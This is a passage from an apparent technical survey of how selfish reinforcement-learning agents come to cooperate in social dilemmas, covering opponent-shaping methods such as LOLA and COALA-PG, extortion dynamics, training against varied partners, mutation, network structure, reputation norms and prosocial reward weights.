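A shared reward can also make learning harder, because each agent's reward depends mostly on what the others do. In the SocialJax version of Clean Up, Guo and colleagues' agents scored 970 with a fully shared reward but 1,780 when they counted the others' rewards at half the weight of their own. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents with a shared reward collected less in total than one agent had collected alone, so all seven would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way and let the seventh harvest.

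When sharing rewards helps agents cooperate, their incentives may not have been the problem. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 split equally among all five agents, and eating either colour makes more of that colour grow. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent gains from eating green, though it gets only 0.4 at first instead of 1, because the others later eat the extra green mushrooms and it gets a share of each. Agents trained with PPO didn't learn this when training started with all five, because the benefit came too late. They did learn it when training started with one agent, which gets the full 2 for a green mushroom, and the others were added gradually. Sharing rewards after that brought no improvement.

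In the SocialJax version of the mushroom game, which had no such gradual start, sharing rewards raised the return from 232 to 398. Part of that gain could come from easier learning, since a shared reward shows agents the full value of a green mushroom at once. Sharing rewards changes both agents' incentives and how soon they discover the benefit of cooperating, so an improvement alone doesn't show whether they had lacked the incentive or had been slow to discover the benefit.

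Another test mixes trained cooperative and selfish policies in different proportions and compares how much an individual agent earns with each. The problem is skill if cooperators earn more but learners don't become cooperators, and incentive if defectors earn more. SocialJax found a social dilemma in Clean Up, as did Willis and colleagues, but they disagree about Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues found that an agent always gained by defecting there, whereas SocialJax found that an agent did better to cooperate if all the others did, as in Stag Hunt. The two studies used different maps and trained policies, and the test covers only policies that have already been trained.

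Tracking skill and cooperation over time can also separate them. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of language-model agents play versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest for five rounds, with hidden rules that stayed the same throughout. In Clean Up, the agents learned most of what they would learn about the cleaning tools in the first two rounds, yet in nearly every team, fewer and fewer agents then did the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, every team used up the apples. The team that lasted longest, five copies of Claude Opus 5.5, had correctly worked out that it should wait for apples to regrow. But from the third round on, almost all of its agents concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway.

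## Learning rules that take the other agent's learning into account

A player that becomes more responsive teaches its partner to cooperate, but an independent learner misses this benefit because it treats its partner's policy as fixed. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how the other agent learns. (Researchers use the word "opponent" even for a partner.)

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of Alice's and Bob's policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected returns. If Alice is an independent learner, she changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). If she is a shaping learner, she changes it to raise

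V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂),

which is her return after Bob's next update. Here ∇₂V₂ is Bob's gradient, the direction in which he moves his parameters to raise his own return, and η is the size of his step. His gradient depends on θ₁, because what pays for Bob depends on how Alice behaves. Alice can therefore compare policies by what they would teach him.

The objective still contains only Alice's return. She uses Bob's return only to predict how he will change his policy. If Bob doesn't learn, his learning rate η is zero and Alice is an ordinary selfish learner again.

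### A small example

Alice and Bob are patient players in a repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Bob currently cooperates with probability 1/2 in every round. Alice cooperates with probability p after he cooperates and q after he defects. When Bob updates, he changes each of his two probabilities by 0.1 times its gradient.

| Alice's p | Alice's q | Her payoff now | Change in Bob's probabilities | Her payoff after his update |
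|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.01 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.10 | 1.20 |

All four policies earn Alice the same against Bob's current policy, but a shaping learner prefers tit-for-tat (last row) because it makes Bob more cooperative. Bob starts to cooperate more once Alice's responsiveness, p − q, exceeds c/b = 1/3.

### LOLA and its successors

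Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known rule of this kind, LOLA. A LOLA learner changes its parameters in proportion to

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The term ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary gradient. The rest is a correction, in which ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a small change in Alice's policy would change Bob's next update, and ∇₂V₁ measures how that change in Bob's update would affect Alice's value, V₁.

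If Alice and Bob both toss coins in the example above, Alice's ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both p and q. LOLA's correction adds 4.5η for p and subtracts 4.5η for q. With η = 0.2, the totals are +0.4 and −1.4, so she moves towards tit-for-tat. With η below 1/9, the correction is too small to outweigh what she immediately loses by cooperating, so both probabilities fall, though q falls faster.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave a reward of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. LOLA still averaged −1.17 when the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games. In the game Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters,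 and about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from moves. Independent learners picked up either colour indiscriminately.

A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. This behaviour can also push players away from outcomes that are stable under ordinary learning. COLA instead looks for a pair of update rules that correctly anticipate each other. *LOQA* (2024) explains that Stable Opponent Shaping mixes LOLA with a rule that has stronger convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents POLA, a rule that depends on how a policy behaves and not on how its parameters encode that behaviour, which makes it better suited to neural networks.

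*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that LOLA considers only the effect on the partner's next update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) instead treats each complete game as one move in a longer game, during which the partner learns. The shaping agent maximises its total reward over the longer game. A simplified version, SHAPER, does this with a single recurrent network that can remember earlier games.

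Another successor, Advantage Alignment, comes close to writing reciprocity into the update. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average action. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out, the rule adds to the agent's own advantage a term proportional to

(sum of the agent's past advantages) × (the other agent's advantage now).

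This term favours actions that help the other agent if the learner has done better than expected so far, and actions that hurt the other agent if the learner has done worse. The rule works with more than two agents and with PPO. However, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and none of the six runs reproduced the published result.

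### Which part of the correction helps

An agent's current policy affects its own future updates as well as its partner's. Shcherbinin and colleagues separated the two effects using Meta-MAPG, a rule that looks several updates ahead and corrects for both. They ran each version of the rule 100 times from matched random starts and counted how often the pair ended up cooperating.

| Learning rule | Stag Hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
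|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With the own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With the peer-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for the whole gain in Stag Hunt. It accounts for most or all of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma, where the confidence intervals for 32% and 37% overlap widely. Taking larger steps with the ordinary gradient left the Stag Hunt figure at 27%, so the gain doesn't come from faster learning.

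The correction helps in Stag Hunt because the stag is worth more to each hunter the more often the other goes for it, so the correction always pushes towards the stag. Take the earlier payoffs of 5 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, and two hunters with the same starting probability of hunting stag. If they use LOLA's formula with η = 0.1, both learn to hunt stag whenever that probability is above 0.4, compared with 0.6 without the correction. On the grid of 441 starting points used by Shcherbinin and colleagues, the correction turned 72 failures into successes and caused no new failures. Most of those 72 points lay near the old boundary between success and failure. Strengthening the correction raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 30% to 63%.

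The correction doesn't vanish at an equilibrium of the original game, so the players settle slightly away from that equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose switching the correction off once the players are inside the cooperative basin. In 80 Stag Hunt runs, this made no measurable difference (42.5% with the correction switched off, 41.25% with it left on).

With neural networks, the benefit nearly disappeared. On the Overcooked task, the version with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for independent PPO, but one of its 25 runs scored 117 and accounts for almost all of that average. In the neural prisoner's dilemma, where the agents had no memory, cooperation collapsed under every rule. In a donation game without memory, Bob saves c by defecting, whatever Alice's policy is, so LOLA's correction is exactly zero.

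### From extortion to cooperation

A shaping learner has an incentive to push past a fair exchange. Suppose Alice cooperates 40% of the time after Bob cooperates and never after he defects. Her responsiveness of 0.4 is just above the threshold of 1/3, so Bob's best reply is to always cooperate. He then earns 0.2 per round and she earns 2.6. This is called extortion, which means making cooperation the other agent's best reply while gaining more from it than they do.

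Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learn to extort independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when they start from Always-Defect. But when they trained two of these extorters against each other, both became cooperative. This may be because each extorter rewards its partner for cooperating, which gives both a reason to cooperate. With the numbers above, two copies of Alice's extortionate policy never cooperate with each other and earn nothing, but either could earn 0.2 by cooperating.

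However, learning-aware agents trained only with each other stayed in mutual defection, while those trained in groups that also contained independent learners reached cooperation. Independent learners change their policies while the learning-aware agent is observing them, so it can learn that responsiveness increases its reward. Other learning-aware agents update too rarely for it to learn this from them. In the mixed group, training with independent learners moves the agent from defection towards extortion, and training with other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation.

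Meulemans and colleagues use the same two pulls to explain LOLA. A LOLA learner simulates its partner taking a few ordinary learning steps from the partner's actual policy. With few steps, the simulated partner learns like an independent learner but still behaves much like the real LOLA partner, so both pulls are present. When the researchers increased the number of steps to 20, the simulated partner moved too far from the real one, so both LOLA agents tried to extort each other and earned little. Adding back some of the ordinary gradient improved their results.

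These experiments used exact gradients. Meulemans and colleagues developed an algorithm called COALA-PG for agents that learn from samples. The learning-aware agent plays a long series of games before updating its policy, while its partner updates after every game. The agent's recurrent network retains information across the whole series, so the agent can react as its partner changes.

The partner learns from a batch of B games at once, so one action in one game has only about 1/B of the influence on the partner's update. But the updated partner then plays in all B games, so COALA-PG credits an action with later rewards across the whole batch. The M-FOS update gives too much weight to the current game, which obscures this small but widespread effect.

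In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group cooperated with each other and extorted independent learners, although nobody told them which kind of partner they faced. They first taught the independent learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the series. The same networks trained with the M-FOS update ended up defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG on CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up in which a player can "zap" the other to freeze it for several steps. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and collected more reward than agents trained with the older methods. When paired with independent learners, COALA-PG agents got those partners to do more of the cleaning. The researchers didn't start the independent learners from random policies because they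 would have learned too slowly from scratch.

Lee and colleagues reimplemented COALA-PG, which has no public code. They reproduced the extortion of independent learners but could not reproduce the cooperation that came from mixed groups. The explanation of how extortion leads to cooperation is convincing for small policies with exact gradients, but its extension to neural networks needs an independent replication.

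### Reciprocity without a model of learning

An agent can also shape its partner without predicting the partner's updates. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, give their agent a model that predicts how the other player will respond to each of its possible actions. The agent also learns Q(s, a, a′), the long-run value to itself of playing a in state s when the other plays a′. It then estimates the other player's value by putting itself in that player's place:

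cooperative value = Q(s, own action, other's action) + α × Q(s, other's predicted action, own action).

The last term swaps the roles, so it measures how good the outcome would be if the agent were the other player. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a second, hostile policy aimed at hurting the other player. The agent normally cooperates, but it keeps a running total of how far the other player's actions fall short of what a cooperator would have done. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

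Both parts of this design are necessary. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the purely cooperative version earned 0.7 per round against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. With the switch, the pair's combined reward reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The design worked even when both agents learned from scratch at the same time. Like the tit-for-tat player in the small example, the agent taught its partner that cooperating brings more reward.

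The benefits were much smaller in CleanUp-lite. The combined reward was about 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for PPO with the switching agent, and 18 for PPO with the purely cooperative agent, all with wide margins of error. The switching agent zapped far more often, which freezes the partner and stops it from cleaning. Retaliation helps when the partner is choosing to defect, but it can hinder players who are struggling to coordinate. The role swap also requires two players with the same actions and similar incentives, though Morri and colleagues found that it still worked when the players' payoffs differed in size.

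### What a shaper must know, and whom it exploits

LOLA requires knowledge of the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which real agents rarely have. Later methods such as COALA-PG and SHAPER need less information and act on their own history of play. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, trains a neural network to serve as the learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network uses the agent's record to adjust the agent's policy, without access to the other agent's policy, rewards or learning rule. DUOS still shaped an independent learner that took steps at least 2.5 times as large as any in its training.

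This answers only part of the objection, because training still uses the missing knowledge. Designers have to simulate plausible learners for the agent to practise on, and DUOS was trained using exact payoffs. An agent that practised on one kind of learner may also meet a very different kind.

The more serious objection is that shaping produces exploiters when only one agent uses it. The exploitation was fairly benign in the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Foerster and colleagues. The table shows the average payoff to the player on the left.

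| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns independently** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The independent learner earned less than its LOLA partner, but more than it would have with another independent learner. Each player gained by switching to LOLA, whichever rule the other used, so two selfish designers would both adopt it and their agents would cooperate.

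Stronger shapers exploit other learners more. Lee and colleagues tested DUOS in a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. By the end of 50 matches against DUOS, an independent learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. The learner averaged 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection, while DUOS averaged 3.96. DUOS achieved this by continually changing its policy. When the researchers fixed its final policy from the start, the independent learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that a small language model trained to shape can exploit another that learns independently in the same game.

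Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and even copies from separate training runs cooperated. Different shaping methods did much worse when paired with each other. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, every pairing of two different methods among LOLA, POLA, M-FOS and SHAPER earned both players less than 2 per round, which is closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to the 3 for mutual cooperation. The reassuring argument from the LOLA table therefore holds only if both designers choose compatible methods.

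Agents that shape their partner's learning can also be exploited. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained POLA agents to play Coins and then matched them against a search algorithm that looked for the highest-scoring reply. The algorithm scored more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating, because POLA anticipates only a few of its partner's learning steps. They therefore trained a new agent against a "detective", a network that approximates the best reply to the agent's current policy. Against this new agent, the search algorithm scored highest by cooperating fully.

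### Found or engineered?

LOLA and COALA-PG are the strongest evidence that selfish learners can find cooperation. Neither method rewards an agent for its partner's success or contains a description of tit-for-tat. The agents learn to reciprocate because it raises their own long-run reward. But their designers had to supply the conditions, including enough memory, a strong enough correction, and either a short look-ahead or a suitable mix of partners. With a 20-step look-ahead or the wrong training group, the same selfish objective led to low rewards.

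Other methods get part of their cooperation from the reward. When DUOS trained against copies of itself, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of both payoffs. Aghajohari and colleagues added training against copies to their method and proved that, in symmetric games, this is equivalent to sharing rewards. Without it, their agents learned to extort and did not cooperate with copies of themselves. The role-swapped term in Morri and colleagues' method also gives weight to an estimate of the other player's payoff.

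Opponent shaping is therefore a way to engineer the learning process so that selfish agents can find cooperative policies more easily, but it doesn't make those policies the default. Even with both corrections, 63% of the prisoner's dilemma runs by Shcherbinin and colleagues failed to reach cooperation.

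## Training against varied partners and in populations

Meulemans and colleagues moved agents from extortion to cooperation by using a purpose-built learning rule and a mixed group of learners. Some of the same researchers have since trained agents to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning, by changing which partners the agents train with.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small recurrent networks on a repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the network saw the game's whole history. Each learner faced another learner in half of its games and a fixed memory-one strategy in the other half. The fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind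 of partner it had.

The paper tests A2C, a standard policy-gradient method for independent learners, and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a method it introduces. PPI trains a network to predict moves, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and makes the moves that do better in simulation more likely. Over ten random seeds, learners of both kinds came to cooperate with each other.

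Both methods ended in mutual defection when the learners met only each other. The same happened when Weis and colleagues kept the varied partners but gave each learner a label for its partner at the start of the game. The label was either a marker that the partner was another learner or the exact probabilities of the partner's fixed strategy.

The random strategies can't be teaching cooperation directly. Against a partner that reacts only to its last move, the learner does better by cooperating if the partner's responsiveness is above c/b = 0.5, which is true of only one such random partner in eight. Against most of the others, it does best to defect. But to do well against all of them, the learner has to work out how each partner behaves and adapt during the game. When partners aren't labeled, it does the same with other learners.

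### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested the intermediate steps separately. They first trained a PPI agent against only the fixed strategies. It learned to find the best reply to each one within a single game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the rewards. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during the game, the weight updates reinforced the change, and both became cooperative.

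An agent in the mixed pool therefore plays two roles that earlier methods gave to different agents. It adapts quickly within a game, so others can extort it, and its weights change slowly in ways that exploit other agents' adaptation. Partway through training, the learners still tried to extort each other in the opening rounds but cooperated more as the game went on.

The evidence for these steps is weaker with A2C. An A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen opponent, compared with about 0.9 for PPI and 1 for mutual cooperation. Its irregular play suggests it had found a weakness in that one opponent. Two A2C extorters moved towards cooperation when trained together, but on some of the five seeds they later went back to defecting.

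PPI networks normally start by learning to predict 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies. In one of the PPI comparisons, Weis and colleagues replaced these games with random moves and also removed the fixed partners, so either change could have caused the defection. The A2C comparison doesn't have this problem.

These results all come from networks with 128 hidden units playing one two-player game for exactly 100 rounds at a time. Weis and colleagues consider this long enough for such small networks to behave as if the game were endless, but a more capable network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

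### How a few reciprocators can spread

Evolutionary models often produce cooperation where pairs of learners don't. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the difference by considering how a few tit-for-tat players could invade a population of defectors. A tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round against a defector and nothing after that, but it earns b − c in every round against another tit-for-tat player.

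If a game lasts n rounds on average and a fraction x of a large population plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player earns xn(b − c) − (1 − x)c per game and a defector earns xb. Tit-for-tat does better when

x > c / [(n − 1)(b − c)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 20, this threshold is 1/38, or 2.6%. A lone mutant still loses, because it has no other reciprocator to meet. In a population of 100, tit-for-tat has an advantage only once four players use it, so the first few players who use it need luck or further mutations to survive.

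Lerer and Peysakhovich say this argument can't apply to their learners, which train in pairs. A learner whose only partner always defects will never meet a reciprocator, and it can't learn to return cooperation because its partner never offers any.

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) compared selfish gradient learners in stable pairs with learners that meet many partners briefly. The brief encounters could reverse the direction of learning. When partner choice was flexible, large populations could reach the best possible payoffs in repeated social dilemmas.

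### Slow learners keep reciprocity alive

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, 2,500 gradient learners all learned to defect when they had the same learning rate. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same average, they reached generous tit-for-tat. This strategy always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which was one half in this game.

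At first, every learner becomes less reciprocal (lower p) and less forgiving (lower q). The fast learners soon defect almost all the time. The slow learners have barely changed by then, and they now face a population of defectors. Against defectors, a learner hardly ever uses p, so its gradient lowers q and leaves p almost unchanged. Slow learners that started with a high p therefore end up close to tit-for-tat.

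These reciprocators make cooperation more rewarding for everyone else. In a population made up only of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, the paper's formulas imply that the defectors start to become more reciprocal once more than a third of the population plays tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat players stay reciprocal even when they make up a much smaller share of the population, because they gain so much from each other.

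To check this explanation, the researchers changed the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. Populations switched from varied rates to equal, sufficiently low ones still reached cooperation, while those switched from equal rates to varied ones still ended in defection. The outcome depended on how many reciprocal learners had survived the collapse.

Varied rates also helped cooperation recover. The researchers disturbed populations that had already reached generous tit-for-tat, in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did. Adding a little random noise to each update could also lead a population with equal rates to cooperation, but an isolated pair with the same noise still learned to defect.

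Different learning speeds can only preserve reciprocity that already exists. The starting strategies were spread evenly over all values of p and q, so some learners began close to tit-for-tat. The result also depends on population size and payoffs. Populations of ten had mixed outcomes, and at some low values of b/c no amount of variation in learning speed preserved reciprocity.

### Choosing partners

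Variety can help even agents that cannot reciprocate. The agents in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* have no memory, and each has a single probability of cooperating. Under the Out-for-Tat rule, two partners stay together if both cooperated and otherwise draw new partners at random.

Cooperating gives an agent a chance to keep a partner that has just cooperated, and that partner is probably more cooperative than average. The expected gain in the next round is b times the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero, so keeping a partner has no value and the agents learn to defect.

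In a two-round game, cooperation increases only if b × variance is greater than 2c. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so b/c must be above 8. (The paper gives a minimum of 4, but its formula implies 8.) Longer games lower this requirement. The paper proves that agents end in defection from any starting distribution if they always stay together or always switch.

### Mutation

In evolutionary models, mutation gives some players a random new strategy. Many studies assume that this happens so rarely that nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any time. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, dropped this assumption. When mutation was rare and strategies reacted only to the partner's last move, they found little cooperation if b/c was below 2. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 1–3%, cooperation was high even when b/c was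 only slightly above 1.

A smaller model shows why. Each player either always defected, always cooperated, or played a generous tit-for-tat that forgave 10% of defections. The benefit-to-cost ratio was about 1.4.

| Mutation rate | Typical population |
|---|---|
| 100% | About a third of each strategy |
| 2.5–6% | Mostly generous tit-for-tat, with about 90% cooperation |
| 0.4% or less | Almost all constant defectors |

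When mutations are rare, generous tit-for-tat sometimes replaces the defectors. But once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators score the same as reciprocators and can spread by chance until defectors return.

More frequent mutation helps at both points in this cycle. It introduces several reciprocators close together, so they more easily reach the number at which reciprocity becomes advantageous. It also keeps a few defectors around, which breaks the tie in favour of reciprocators.

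Too much mutation reduces cooperation. The population then contains many random strategies that hardly punish defection, so constant defection earns the most against them. As Tkadlec and colleagues raised the mutation rate from very low values, cooperation rose to a peak, dropped sharply, then returned to 50% when every strategy was random.

### Groups and very rare strategies

Friendly rivals are strategies that cooperate fully with each other and never earn less than their opponent. They make up about 4 in 10 million memory-three strategies, and they stayed rare in simulations where every player played every other. Murase and Baek also simulated 1,000 groups of two, in which players played only their groupmate. Players mostly imitated their groupmate if it earned more, but occasionally imitated someone from another group or switched to a random strategy.

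A strategy survives in a group of two by earning at least as much as the other player, but to spread to other groups, it has to earn a lot in absolute terms. It can do this by cooperating with copies of itself.

No strategy with one round of memory could do both. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift often spread from cooperative groups to groups of defectors, but the defectors there almost always replaced it. The two strategies coexisted for long periods, and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level.

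With three rounds of memory, friendly rivals could enter a group of defectors and survive there. They became the most common type, and cooperation came close to 100%, even at benefit-to-cost ratios too low for cooperation in a population without groups.

A search can therefore find rare strategies if it makes enough attempts and keeps what it finds. Suppose a simulation runs for 100 million steps and tries a new random strategy in 1% of them. With the sampling method of Murase and Baek, about eight of those million strategies would be friendly rivals with two rounds of memory. Once one of them spreads through a group, other groups copy it.

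Friendly rivals also dominated only when there was more than about one mutation for every thousand imitations of strategies from outside the group. When mutations were rarer, other cooperative strategies that tied with friendly rivals but were easier to exploit could replace them by chance. More frequent mutation kept producing hostile strategies, which eliminated the exploitable ones before they could take over.

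A gradient learner would probably find friendly rivals much harder to reach than the simulated mutants did, because the mutants could jump to any strategy, whereas a gradient learner needs a path along which every small step raises its reward. Friendly rivals must also choose some moves with certainty, so an agent that always acts with some randomness can only come close to one. Murase and Baek expect that selection in groups would still favour strategies close to friendly rivals, but they did not test this. They also note that smaller mutations could change their results.

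### Networks

A network limits which partners an agent can meet. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-learners on randomly generated networks with b/c = 5. In each interaction, an agent played a random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last action, which might have been directed at someone else.

Denser networks led to more defection. When each pair of agents was linked independently with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy several times in a row, which has much the same effect as caring less about the future.

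They also replaced some local links with random ones while keeping the average number of neighbours the same. This shortened the average path between agents and increased defection. They conclude that short paths let defection spread faster. But random links also break up clusters of agents that share neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause.

Geng and colleagues derived a limit on group size for a different kind of network game. Each member of a group of k can contribute c to a common pot, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally. The multiplier is r₁ in a healthy environment and r₂ in a degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the share of defectors, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. Contributing in both environments is stable when

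k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂),

provided that γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. With r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, groups of four can sustain cooperation but groups of five can't. A single defector in a larger group does less damage to the environment and bears a smaller share of it.

### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still reciprocate if they know how their partner treated others. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of 500 Q-learners a public reputation, good or bad. After each one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a fixed norm updated the players' reputations. The middle columns of the table show the reputation an agent gets for each action.

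| Norm | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | Cooperation |
| Image Scoring | bad | bad | good | good | Defection |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good | Defection |

Under the two successful norms, an agent can refuse to help a partner with a bad reputation without losing its own good one, but under the other two, refusing to help a defector makes the agent look like a defector too.

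Geng and colleagues found that cooperation under Image Scoring can be stable, which seems to contradict this. However, their agents always defected against partners with a bad reputation and learned only how to treat the others, so they could not stop punishing to protect their own reputation.

Even under a good norm, cooperation spreads quickly only after enough agents have started to discriminate. Before that tipping point, reciprocators and defectors compete. Stern Judging needs fewer discriminating agents than Simple Standing. Whether a population reaches the tipping point also depends on the details of the learning algorithm, and noisier updates helped.

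The incentive is much clearer when everyone else already follows the norm. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) trained a single learner against fixed populations that used Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Following the gradient of its own return led the learner to treat partners very differently depending on their reputations.

### Does the variety have to be designed?

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to large pretrained models, which already learn in context and train on diverse behaviour. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* goes further and describes varied learning rates as requiring "no engineering at all". Agents outside the laboratory do differ in strategy and learning speed, but the experiments relied on particular kinds of variety.

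One requirement is that the variety of partners lasts. Selfish learners that start with random strategies tend to become defectors, which removes the reciprocal partners that would make cooperation worthwhile. Weis and colleagues used partners with fixed strategies, so their pool stayed varied throughout training. In the other models, slow learners or a constant supply of mutants preserved the variety.

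Agents also can't simply rely on labels. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, labels removed the need to work out how a partner behaves. Son and colleagues found a different problem when agents could choose their partners. If agents could identify each other but saw only one past action, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. They think this is because a defector needs to find only one victim, while a cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of the many defectors that choose it. With five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and the labels no longer made a significant difference. Agents in real systems often have names or accounts, so anonymity may be a design choice.

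Random strategies are also less useful in larger games. In the prisoner's dilemma, five random numbers are enough to produce a partner that rewards cooperation or punishes defection. In a game like Clean Up, a random policy mostly wanders, so few partners in a pool of such policies would reciprocate.

Designers of larger games therefore choose the pool of training partners deliberately. *PopGen* (2026) generates partners with different styles of play for the cooking game Overcooked. Increasing the number of distinct agents in a pool of eight from three to four improved the trained agent's performance with new partners by 34%. *PopGen* also warns that incoherent partners can teach habits that are useless or harmful with realistic ones. Because the agents in Overcooked share a reward, this result shows that variety helps them coordinate, but it doesn't show that variety makes selfish agents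 cooperate.

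## Putting other agents' welfare into the reward

Agents that share a reward, like those in Overcooked, can't gain at each other's expense. A designer can remove some or all of the conflict from a social dilemma in the same way, by adding other agents' payoffs to each agent's training reward. Researchers call the combined reward a prosocial reward.

### How much weight is enough

The simplest prosocial reward is an agent's own payoff plus w times the other agent's. In the donation game, cooperating costs the agent c and gives the other agent b, which adds wb to the first agent's reward. In a single round, cooperating is therefore the better choice, whatever the other agent does, when

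w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, any weight above 1/3 is enough.

Smaller weights also help in the repeated game. One extra act of cooperation raises the chance that the partner cooperates next by p − q, the partner's responsiveness. That later move gives the agent b and costs the partner c, so cooperating pays when

wb − c + γ(p − q)(b − wc) > 0.

The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.95, with p and q equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

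| Weight w | Responsiveness needed | Share of random partners above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 36% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 69% |
| 1 | none | 100% |

A partner with negative responsiveness cooperates more after a defection. At w = 1, cooperating pays even with such a partner.

Two agents with w = 1 also maximise the same number, the sum of their payoffs. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this is equivalent to "one super-agent" controlling both players. The usual convergence guarantees for a single learner then apply, whereas selfish learners that adapt to each other have no such guarantees. The agents may still lack the skill to cooperate, but they have no reason to exploit each other.

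Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that the cooperative basin in Stag Hunt grows with the weight w that either player gives to the other's payoff. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, a selfish hunter should go for the stag if the other does so more than 60% of the time. For a prosocial hunter with w = 1, the threshold is 30%, because it also counts what its partner gains. Under direct gradient ascent, the share of starting points that lead to the stag rises from 32% for two selfish hunters to 63% if one is prosocial and 82% if both are.

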